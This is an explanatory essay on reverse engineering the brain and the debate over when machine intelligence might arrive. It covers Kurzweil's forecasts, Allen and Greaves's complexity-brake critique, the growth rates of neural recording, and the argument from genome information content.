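# Reverse engineering the brain and the timing of machine intelligence

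## What it means to reverse engineer a brain

Reverse engineering the brain means studying a brain to build a machine that works like it. In engineering, the term means working out the design of a finished device without its plans. According to MIT School of Science's *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, for the brain this means starting with measurements of it at work and reasoning back to models of how it works.

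The American inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to make the idea famous. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that computers would soon match the human brain in raw computing power and that brain science would soon show how to program them. He expected these advances to produce human-level AI by 2029, meaning a machine that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves later replied that brain science moves far too slowly for such dates, and several neuroscientists made similar objections.

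Like Kurzweil, the US National Academy of Engineering thought the project worthwhile. In February 2008 it put reverse engineering the brain on its list of 14 grand challenges for the century, without setting a deadline. Modha (2008), in *Reverse-engineer the brain*, reproduced the academy's text, in which the academy blamed AI's slow progress partly on designers who had paid little attention to real brains. The academy hoped for better computers and for medical gains, such as a chip that would carry signals around a damaged hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories. Roysam, Shain and Ascoli (2009), in *The Central Role of Neuroinformatics*, called reverse engineering the brain the academy's grandest challenge.

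### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Its branching dendrites collect input from other neurons, and when the input is strong enough, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets another neuron at a tiny junction, the synapse. There the spike releases neurotransmitters, chemicals that cross the gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire.

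The simplest useful model of a neuron is the point neuron, which treats the whole cell as one unit. Each incoming synapse i has a strength wᵢ, which is positive if the synapse excites the cell and negative if it inhibits it. If xᵢ is the activity arriving at that synapse, the model neuron fires when the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ passes a threshold.

Real neurons are more complicated. They fire at different rates depending on their input, sometimes in rapid bursts and sometimes slowly, and much of mental life seems to depend on many neurons firing in synchrony. The academy's text, in Modha's copy, describes these firing patterns as a code that researchers had yet to decipher. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments, or track the channels in its membrane that let charged atoms through. People disagree about how much of that detail matters.

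A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and over 100 trillion synapses, an average of more than a thousand synapses per neuron. Neurons vary widely, but this average is well below the tens of thousands of connections that the academy gave as typical. Writers often round the number of neurons up. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), for example, gives 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

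A brain's synapses also change through activity. This process, called plasticity, is the basis of learning and memory. Some changes last only a moment, while others involve connections growing or disappearing altogether. A connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them, shows the wiring at one instant. To keep behaving like the original brain, a model also needs the rules by which the wiring changes.

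### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", terms people often use interchangeably, following definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches a brain's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

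Their example is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely produce a made-up answer, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

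So a good match on familiar material cannot show which kind of model one has. The difference appears in situations that the training data did not cover.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven scales:

- the accuracy of the wiring
- the share of neurons included
- the variety of cell types
- plasticity
- the detail of each model neuron
- neuromodulation, meaning chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond
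- resolution in time

They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. They also set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation, but they note that meeting it does not make the model a good one, since fidelity is measured separately.

The phrase "a chosen level of detail" makes the definition vague. One laboratory might model point neurons and another might model molecules, and each could call the result an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open empirical question which level a faithful copy needs. They list factors that might matter, including hormones and glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells.

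The diary model's failure to be a particular person may not matter much for human-level AI, though, because a machine doesn't need any chemist's childhood to do a chemist's work.

### Copying a brain and learning from one

"Reverse engineering the brain" covers two projects, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

One approach is to copy a particular brain by reproducing its structure in software. Researchers would record the living brain's activity, then chemically preserve the dead tissue, slice it, image the slices and trace the wiring. Finally, they would fit a computer model to both the activity and the wiring data. Copying is attractive because, in principle, it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. A good enough copy should reproduce whatever made the original clever. But without a theory, nobody knows which details are safe to leave out.

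The other project is to extract principles, such as the way the brain learns from experience, and build something new on them. The engineer can discard most of the biology, but only after understanding which parts are essential to those principles. The MIT School of Science piece argues that engineers should still study brains because many different algorithms could account for a single human ability, and the right one is hard to find without brain measurements to narrow the search.

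The standard comparison is with flight. An aircraft gets lift from its wings, as a bird does, but has no feathers. Accounts differ on how much aircraft designers learned from birds. The academy says aeronautical engineers achieved flight without learning much from them. *Neuroscience needs engineers*, an essay in The Transmitter by a neuroscientist in Cambridge University's engineering department, credits the study of birds with many of the early insights, although designers abandoned flapping and found another source of thrust. The essay ranks the design of the wing, and of surfaces that change shape to steer and steady the craft, as more fundamental to powered flight than propulsion.

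The same essay mentions rockets, which flew by propulsion alone centuries before aeroplanes. Rockets add a possibility that the comparison between AI and flight usually leaves out. A flapping machine copies the bird, an aeroplane uses some of the bird's principles, and a rocket does neither. AI might likewise copy the brain, use some of its principles, or do neither.

The relevance of evidence about the brain depends on which project a forecaster has in mind. If mapping a human brain would take a century, that would be strong evidence against copying one soon, much weaker evidence against extracting only its learning rules soon, and no evidence against soon building an intelligent machine that doesn't imitate the brain. Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on extracting the brain's principles. He thought copying a particular person's mind, which he called "uploading", would be harder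 and would become possible by 2040.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he argues that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In 2005 he put the doubling time for such technologies at about a year and claimed that the growth rate was also rising, because success attracted more money. He included brain scanning among these technologies, with its resolution and bandwidth doubling every year. Twenty such doublings multiply a quantity by about a million, so a task that looked hopeless in 2005 could look nearly finished to him by 2025.

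| Milestone in Kurzweil's 2005 book | Date |
|---|---|
| Supercomputers with enough power to emulate human intelligence | about 2010 |
| The same power in a machine the size of a personal computer | about 2020 |
| Detailed understanding of how every brain region works | about 2025 |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | mid-2020s |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| The Singularity | 2045 |

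A machine passes the Turing test if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person. Kurzweil treated passing as the sign that a machine's intelligence is indistinguishable from a human's. The Singularity usually means a predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee.

Brain scanning is in the middle rows of the table. Better scans would let researchers model one brain region after another, and the models would supply the software that the hardware needed. Kurzweil counted "a couple dozen" regions already modelled, out of several hundred, so the number would have to double about four times to cover them all. The plan depends on the number of working models growing as fast as scanning resolution, which may not happen.

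In 2010 he made the more modest claim that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades. This moved the date to about 2030 and made the claim easier to satisfy, since one can understand how something works in principle without a detailed account of every part. The stronger claim has already failed, as Zanichelli and colleagues still listed inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem in September 2025.

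Yet Kurzweil based his headline dates on trends in computing rather than on brain science. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), a radio interview, he explained that most of his predictions came from one chart, which shows how much computation a constant dollar buys. He estimated how much computation a human mind needs and read the year off the chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises similar reasoning for the 2045 date: by the 2040s, the computing capacity that people produce each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The same summary quotes him conceding that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", so his dates also depended on neuroscience supplying the software in time.

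The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown somewhat more slowly than Kurzweil described in 2005. By his own figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005, which works out to one doubling every 16 months over roughly 18 years. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. His chart also doesn't show the growth rate rising. He describes the line as roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, which means the rate was roughly constant. The gain is still enormous, and he did not change his dates.

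In the 2024 book he repeats both predictions, 2029 for the Turing test, a date he has given since 1999, and 2045 for the Singularity. In a Science Friday interview that June, he said he was "sticking with that prediction" for 2045 and thought the 2029 milestone would probably come early. He also described that milestone more broadly, as the point where a computer can do anything a human can.

Kurzweil did change the role he gives the brain. In 2005 he expected brain scans to yield the software for machine intelligence. In 2024 he cites language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as evidence that he is on schedule, and he describes deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Nobody built those models by scanning a neocortex region by region. His Singularity still depends on neuroscience because it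 involves people as well as machines. He expects people to connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and so multiply human intelligence millions of times by 2045. A delay in brain science could therefore make him wrong about 2045 without affecting his earlier date for machine intelligence.

Researchers disagree about how much AI still needs from the study of brains. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), who include the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, say neuroscience has long been an essential driver of progress in AI, and call for more investment in research that combines the two fields. Ankit Patel, who works in a neuroscience department at Baylor College of Medicine, took nearly the opposite view at a 2024 workshop (National Academies, *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience*, 2024). He held that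 building powerful AI no longer takes insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power, and that reviewers should be sceptical of grant proposals that promise otherwise. He allowed, however, that the brain's ability to learn from few examples might point to more efficient algorithms.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. AI may well have taken its first ideas from the brain and yet need nothing more from it. The second part matters to a forecaster, who needs to know whether the date of human-level AI depends on progress in neuroscience.

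## The argument that brain science is too slow for a near singularity

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves (2011) made the best-known case against Kurzweil's dates in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for MIT Technology Review. Allen knew the field as a funder, having founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science in 2003. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, the essay came out just before that year's Singularity Summit in New York.

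Allen and Greaves did not call the Singularity impossible. They thought it was a very long way off, and they expected people to be still wondering at the end of this century whether it was near. They objected to an assumption that Kurzweil's schedule needs, namely that scientific understanding of the brain will speed up enormously. The steps below follow AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts:

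1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
4. Engineers are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan is no use without knowledge of how the parts behave.
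5. AI researchers are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from three separate judgements of "unlikely". If each route had a one in five chance of success by 2045, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Allen and Greaves could answer that the chances are not independent, since they think the same obstacle slows all three routes. The overall probability would then stay closer to one in five.

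### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves called this obstacle the complexity brake. As scientists look more closely at a natural system, they usually need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a long passage in which they contrast the brain with a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer who understands one understands the rest. They wrote that evolution and the environment have individually refined every circuit in a brain, and that closer study keeps revealing more variation.

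Allen and Greaves added that discoveries about the brain come irregularly and unpredictably. Their examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use) and the arrangement of the cortex in columns. Some of these findings forced researchers to rethink what they had considered settled. Allen and Greaves saw no sign in brain science of the steady exponential growth that Kurzweil had found in computing.

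However, finding more complexity doesn't by itself slow progress. A biologist who discovers a new type of neuron has more to explain, but also knows more. Progress slows only if the effort each advance takes grows faster than the effort available, counting new researchers, money and instruments. Allen and Greaves gave no figures for either.

A good theory can also make a subject simpler. A reader raised this objection with Kling, an economist who thinks the brake also affects cancer research and macroeconomics, and pointed out that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton. Another reader answered that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there. Both could be right, since physicists after Newton found much that his laws don't cover, and engineers still use those laws to build bridges.

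Neuroscientists have seen both effects since they began to record from large groups of neurons at once, which fits the complexity brake well. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which only about 18% of the neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex responded to striped test patterns. The activity of many neurons in visual areas instead tracked the animal's fidgeting. Earlier researchers had missed much of this because they tended to pick out neurons that responded strongly to the stimulus.

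But larger samples also revealed simplicity that a handful of electrodes could not have shown. Activity that looked bewildering in a few neurons was often the sum of a small number of shared patterns. In one study of higher visual cortex, the most prominent pattern predicted an animal's choices almost as well as the complete data did.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*. He said he had written the book to answer just such criticisms, including the claim that the brain is too complicated.

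He answered the point about irregular discoveries by comparing research to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, yet the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable, and he thought the same was true of individual research projects and the overall trend. The comparison suits the price of computing, because thousands of teams contribute small improvements. It suits brain science only if understanding also builds up from many small contributions. If understanding depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs, as Allen and Greaves believed, there are too few events for the irregularities to average out.

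Kurzweil answered the point about complexity by comparing the brain to the pancreas, whose islet cells release insulin when blood sugar rises. An engineer who wants to build an artificial pancreas can study one islet cell, work out what it does and apply the same description to many others, without simulating every structure inside every cell. Kurzweil conceded that the brain varies far more than the pancreas but argued that it too repeats the same functions on a massive scale. He also argued that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit, a claim that some biologists dispute.

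The pancreas example works because physiologists already knew that islet cells matter for the insulin they make, so they could ignore most of what else goes on inside them. Nobody can yet describe the function of a patch of neocortex so briefly. Repetition reduces the number of different parts researchers have to study, but it doesn't make any one part easier to understand.

Kurzweil has a stronger answer to the claim that every circuit is unique. Allen and Greaves themselves attribute some of the variation to the environment, and circuits that start out alike can become different through experience. Anyone copying a particular brain would have to capture those differences, but someone building a machine that learns would need only the common starting design and the rules of learning, because its circuits could then develop through experience.

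### Copying without understanding

Allen and Greaves used the example of a bird to explain why scanning a brain would not be enough to duplicate it. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate how the bird flies in different conditions, because programmers also need to know how all the parts work together. Allen and Greaves thought a wiring diagram of the brain would similarly leave out how the neurons behave and how their connections change.

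Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

The two sides mean different things by "understanding." A programmer who knew the stiffness of each feather, the force of each muscle and the physics of air could in principle calculate a bird's flight without first having a theory of flight. An anatomical diagram gives none of those quantities. Likewise, someone copying a brain wouldn't need a theory of thought, but would need to know how each type of neuron and synapse turns inputs into outputs and changes with activity. So Cannon is right that copying doesn't require an explanation of intelligence, and Allen and Greaves are right that it requires much more than a scan of the brain's structure.

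Allen and Greaves also made the stronger claim that researchers had tried hundreds of times to join simulated neurons together, and had always found that they needed to know what the neurons were for. That may be because the modellers lacked measurements of the individual parts and had to fill the gaps by reasoning from the circuit's purpose. If so, better measurements would strengthen Cannon's case.

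### Building an equivalent from scratch

The bird example doesn't apply to machines that don't copy a brain, since an aeroplane flies without simulating a bird. For these machines, Allen and Greaves relied on AI's record up to 2011. They called its programs brittle, meaning that they did one task well and failed at others. A program for medical diagnosis might contain very detailed knowledge of the body and still be unable to work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They also thought the complexity brake applied to AI research.

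In a forum discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter doubted Kurzweil's schedule but objected that Allen treated replicating human intelligence as a prerequisite. The commenter also guessed that once a machine could make the inference about the tightrope walker, human-level AI would probably not be far off. This part of the essay has aged worst, because language models now make such inferences easily.

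Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses a dialogue to address a more general form of the appeal to complexity. A character called Shorty argues that giant artificial neural networks could reach human-level intelligence because they resemble brains, just as winged machines could fly because they resemble birds. His opponent, Longs, lists the differences. For example, artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from errors to adjust the connections, while the brain probably does something else. The length of the list proves little, since birds and aeroplanes also differ in many ways. A sceptic has to show that a particular difference stops the machine from working.

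### Linden, Horgan, Bray and Nicolelis

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, criticised Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far* (2011), a few months before Allen and Greaves did. He accepted that biological data were growing exponentially, but argued that understanding was growing only linearly and that Kurzweil had confused the two.

A collection of data that doubles every year grows about a millionfold in 20 years, while a body of understanding that gains a tenth of its original size every year only triples. Linden's argument therefore doesn't depend on a complexity brake, because even understanding that grows at a steady pace falls far behind Kurzweil's curve.

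In another post, Cannon (2011) granted that people would keep gathering data they don't understand. He thought this was manageable, since parents have always raised children they don't fully understand. But parents don't have to build a child from measurements, and Linden's complaint was about how long the building would take.

The science journalist John Horgan argued in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which patterns of spikes represent perceptions, memories and intentions. A researcher who only counts spikes per second could miss information that depends on their exact timing. Horgan also stressed the variety of the brain's parts. Researchers had found scores of neuron types in the visual system alone, and hormones and growth factors also affect thought.

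Horgan's objection is mostly about timing, because scientists may yet decipher the neural code. It is also a bigger problem for people who want to extract the brain's principles than for people who want to copy a brain, because a sufficiently faithful copy would use the code even if nobody could read it.

The Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray argued that a great deal of computing goes on inside cells. Proteins switch one another on and off in networks that act like circuits, which let even a single-celled organism sense and respond to its surroundings. If neurons also compute with molecules, a model built from point neurons leaves out much of what the brain does.

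According to SmartData Collective, another speaker agreed with Bray that the complexity was daunting, but he showed a simulation of a synapse releasing its neurotransmitter and said that growing computer power would let scientists model the brain one step at a time. He said incomplete models would help by showing what was missing. This is a good answer to the claim that molecular detail makes a brain model impossible, but it doesn't show when scientists will find the missing pieces. Bray's argument is strongest against forecasts that assume a simple neuron.

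Miguel Nicolelis, a Duke University neuroscientist known for brain implants that let animals control machines, said in 2013 that the brain is not computable and that no engineering can reproduce it. He argued that its most important features come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, and he compared it to the stock market, which nobody can predict by calculation. If he is right, better scanners and faster computers will never be enough to reverse engineer the brain, and there is no point in debating when it will happen.

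An unpredictable process can still be computable. A process is computable if a step-by-step procedure can work out its course from its starting state to any desired accuracy. The weather is nonlinear, and tiny measurement errors grow until a detailed forecast for next month is worthless, but meteorologists can still simulate realistic weather. A simulated brain might likewise drift from the original and still think well. To prove his conclusion, Nicolelis would have to show that the brain does something no computation can approximate, and nonlinearity doesn't show that. Even then, he would have ruled out other kinds of intelligent machine only if intelligence depends on the part that computers can't reproduce.

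### How fast neural recording has grown

The sceptics who argue about timing offer few numbers. AI Impacts concluded that Allen had not given enough support for anyone to evaluate his claims about the speed of progress, and noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. We can't predict whether researchers will reach a given point by a given date just from knowing that progress is slow and there is far to go. To judge this, AI Impacts wanted comparable measures of achievement and of rates of progress in both brain science and AI.

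Brain science has at least one such measure, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. According to Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, they collected 56 studies, beginning with the single electrodes of the 1950s, and plotted the largest number of neurons recorded in each period. The points fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of 7.4 years, give or take 0.4.

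Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Musacchio judges that this forecast has largely held. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons, using imaging or Neuropixels probes, which are thin silicon needles with dense rows of electrodes.

So recording has grown exponentially, as Kurzweil would expect, but very slowly by his standards. Doubling every 7.4 years produces only about a 6.5-fold increase in 20 years, while his yearly doubling of scanning resolution implies a millionfold gain. The two quantities are different, but the contrast is still striking. Kording (2011) pointed out in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* that computers had doubled in speed about every two years and that DNA sequencing had improved even faster.

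The rate also gives a rough date for recording a whole human brain. If researchers can now record N₀ neurons and the number doubles every d years, reaching N neurons takes d × log₂(N/N₀) years. Going from 1,000 neurons to 86 billion takes about 26.4 doublings. At 7.4 years per doubling, that takes 195 years, so the first complete recording would come around 2221.

Growth has since been faster than that. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a website that follows the trend, still gives a doubling time of about seven years. But according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on a neuroscience blog, Stevenson had revised his estimate to six years, and a further analysis gave him 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. The blog's own model, which allows the growth rate to rise, put the doubling time in 2021 at 3.6 years for electrodes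 and slightly under two years for imaging, which detects active neurons by the light they give off.

The table below applies the same formula to each estimate. The electrode rows start from 1,000 neurons in 2026. The imaging row starts from one million mouse neurons in 2021, the record given by Urai and colleagues.

| Method | Doubling time | Estimate from | Years needed | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
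| Electrodes | 7.4 years | Stevenson and Kording | 195 | about 2221 |
| Electrodes | 6 years | Stevenson, in xcorr | 158 | about 2184 |
| Electrodes | 4.5 to 5.6 years | Stevenson, in xcorr | 119 to 148 | about 2145 to 2174 |
| Electrodes | 3.6 years, held constant | xcorr | 95 | about 2121 |
| Imaging | 2 years | xcorr, rounded up | 33 | about 2054 |

The starting number of neurons matters less than the doubling time. Starting with 10,000 neurons instead of 1,000 would bring the electrode dates forward by only 12 to 25 years. Continued acceleration would matter more. xcorr's accelerating model projects electrode recordings of a million neurons by 2045, whereas a constant doubling time of 3.6 years would delay this until about 2062.

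Imaging is the only method in the table that comes near Kurzweil's date of 2045, but it is also the hardest to apply to people. The usual technique detects calcium, which rises inside a neuron after it fires, so it shows only roughly when each spike occurred. Light also scatters in the milky tissue of a human brain, whereas a larval zebrafish is transparent. Researchers would also have to genetically modify a person's neurons to make them glow. In an article by Adam Piore that Caltech reproduces, one physicist proposes sliding very thin silicon shanks throughout the brain to emit and detect light from inside it. Extending the imaging trend to 86 billion human neurons assumes that researchers will solve all these problems on schedule.

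Predictions from a slow trend can fail too. Kording told Piore that at the existing pace "we'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain." By 2021 researchers had imaged a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex, although without exact spike times. Urai and colleagues speculate that recording every neuron in a mouse could be anywhere from two decades to more than a century away.

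Stevenson and Kording's data also allow a rough check of Linden's claim that understanding grows linearly. They tested how well statistical models could predict when a neuron would spike. Models that included interactions between neurons improved in proportion to the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, while models that treated each neuron separately did not improve. Each doubling of the number of recorded neurons therefore added about the same amount of accuracy to the models with interactions. If that number doubles every 7.4 years, their accuracy grows linearly over time.

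This is close to what Linden described, although predicting spikes is a narrow kind of understanding. Musacchio notes that the result comes from recordings of only a tiny fraction of the relevant neurons, and that accuracy should level off once researchers record most of a neuron's inputs. The analysis also gets harder as recordings grow, because doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the pairs that might interact. Kording expected cheaper experiments to shift the main difficulty from obtaining data to interpreting it.

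A complete recording may not be necessary. Urai and colleagues point out that if many neurons carry overlapping information, recording more of them may add little, depending on the question. That would help anyone looking for general principles, and it means the dates in the table are not forecasts of human-level AI. A complete recording would not be sufficient either. In 2013 researchers recorded about 80% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and much of the activity in such small brains remains unexplained.

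## How much design information the brain contains

Kurzweil based part of his answer to the complexity brake on the size of the human genome. Every brain grows from a fertilised egg, and the DNA in that egg holds less data than many computer programs. He inferred that the brain's basic design must be simpler than the finished organ looks. If he is right, engineers have much less to work out than Allen and Greaves feared.

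### From base pairs to lines of code

Kurzweil gave the calculation in August 2010, around the time of that year's Singularity Summit, and Ganapati reported it for Wired in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. There are four possible letters, so each needs two bits, and the whole genome needs about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million.

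Much of the human genome is repetitive. One short stretch, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times. Kurzweil estimates that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding any information, would leave about 50 million bytes. He attributes half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain and equates it with a million lines of code. According to Ganapati, the computational neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a human brain.

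The compressed figure is the least secure of these numbers. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil put the genome's useful content at 23 million bytes, and in his 2005 book he gave a range of 30 to 100 million. Fifty million bytes is about 0.13 bits per letter. Compression programs designed for DNA still need roughly 1.7 bits per letter for bacteria and 1.8 for yeast, and the human genome is not repetitive enough to close that gap. However, if natural selection preserves only about a tenth of the genome, as some geneticists estimate, that part is about 75 million bytes, which is similar to the compressed figure.

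Assigning half to the brain is also a guess, because many genes help to build several organs. Lines of code are an imprecise unit too. Source code is repetitive and shrinks several-fold when compressed, so 25 million compressed bytes would correspond to a few million lines.

These corrections don't weaken the argument much. Even if the genome is left uncompressed and all of it is assigned to the brain, its 750 million bytes come to 30 million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. That is a very large program, but people have written programs that large. Kurzweil was answering critics who thought a brain would take trillions of lines.

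### Description length

Kurzweil's figure estimates description length, the length of the shortest set of instructions that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, such as "write 01 half a million times". A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. The first million digits of pi have a short description even though they look as random as coin tosses, because a program of a few lines can print them.

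Anyone who finds a working description of an object has put a ceiling on the length of the shortest one. The genome is a working description of a brain, but only in combination with something that can read it. The instruction about 01 works because the reader knows English. DNA needs an egg cell that can turn genes into proteins, the laws of chemistry, and surroundings in which an embryo and then a child can develop. So the ceiling is really a sum:

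D ≤ G + M + P + E

Here D is the brain's design information, G is the length of the genome, M describes the egg's machinery, P describes the laws of physics and chemistry, and E is whatever the environment contributes. Kurzweil judged in 2005 that M would not change the order of magnitude. That is plausible, since the genome contains the recipes for most of the machinery. P is probably short as well, because physicists can write the relevant equations in very little space. Kurzweil and his critics disagree mostly about E.

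Description length also doesn't measure running time. A program that calculated an embryo's growth from the laws of chemistry might be fairly short but need far more computing power than anyone could supply.

### The exchange with PZ Myers

PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, was furious at the Wired report. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he took Kurzweil to be proposing to derive a brain from its DNA. The report did not describe such a plan, but it gave the date 2020 in its headline and attributed to Kurzweil the claim that the brain's design is in the genome.

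Myers answered that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells use them. A brain develops through interactions among cells, which depend on each cell's surroundings and history, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of these interactions. Myers called the genome the data and development the program, so anyone who started from DNA would have to simulate all of development to get a brain.

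Kurzweil denied proposing this. He said he had spoken of two decades rather than one, and had mentioned the genome only to show that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists claim. He still held that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. As further evidence of simplicity, he pointed out that the cerebellum, which helps with skills such as catching a ball, contains a module of four neuron types repeated about ten billion times.

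Myers replied in a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, that the date had never been his point. He now argued that the size of a seed cannot limit the complexity of the result if later steps keep adding information. He imagined someone counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must contain very little information, even though a perfect copy of the processor would not include the games.

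Whether Myers is right depends on where the added information comes from. Interactions among cells can produce great variety without adding any design information, just as a short program can produce the digits of pi. If the outcome follows from the seed and the rules, they are a full description of it. Only chance and the environment, which come from outside, can add to the total.

Some of what Myers had in mind is due to chance. He noted that every pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. Kurzweil had already allowed for this in the Edge essay, where he described the genome as a set of processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves. An engineer who wants a working brain, rather than a copy of a particular person's brain, can generate random differences with a short program.

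The environment's role is harder to dismiss. The neurologist Steven Novella reviewed the exchange that month in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He thought it made no biological sense for Kurzweil to speak of the brain before it interacts with its environment, because a developing brain always has one. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also disputed the point about repetition. Each copy of a cortical module has its own connections to the rest of the brain and the body, and he thought these were meaningful, so "repeat a billion times" would be a poor description.

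Novella mostly agreed with Myers, but thought Myers was too harsh and expected scientists to reverse engineer the brain eventually. Novella was right that the environment shapes the brain's design as well as its memories. But an engineer may not have to specify that contribution, because a machine with cameras, a body and a microphone can sense light, gravity and human speech for itself. Kurzweil's limit therefore holds for the starting description, provided that the machine then learns from its environment somewhat as a child does.

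### The size of an adult brain

Myers's processor comparison works much better for an adult brain, whose synapses hold information from experience just as software holds information from programmers. The genome limits neither the number of facts a person can learn nor the size of a file that records the result.

The size of that file is easy to estimate. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. If the file lists each neuron's outgoing synapses in turn, each entry only has to name the neuron on the far side. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The whole list takes:

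10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 460 terabytes

Another five bits per synapse, enough to record 32 levels of strength, would bring the total to about 525 terabytes (trillion bytes). A more efficient encoding could be smaller, because neurons connect mostly to others nearby. If every partner were among the nearest million neurons, 20 bits would identify it, and the list of partners would shrink to 250 terabytes. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives about 260 terabytes for the cortex alone.

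| Description | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Brain's share of the genome, by Kurzweil's estimate | 25 megabytes |
| Whole genome, compressed, by Kurzweil's estimate | 50 megabytes |
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 750 megabytes |
| Wiring of an adult brain, without strengths | 460 terabytes |
| Wiring of an adult brain, with strengths | 525 terabytes |

The wiring list is about 600,000 times as long as the uncompressed genome and about nine million times as long as Kurzweil's compressed version. Kurzweil's own comparisons range from a factor of a million in the Edge essay to about a billion in the 2005 book. *Singularity Schtick*, a hostile Scientific American blog post, quotes him as writing that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears".

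Copying a particular person would require hundreds of terabytes of data, and possibly more, since the list leaves out cell types, chemical signals and the rules of plasticity. The sceptics are right about this, and Kurzweil doesn't disagree. He told Wired that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. But the 460 terabytes figure does not measure how much a person knows, because some of the wiring is accidental and a different arrangement could probably have stored the same knowledge.

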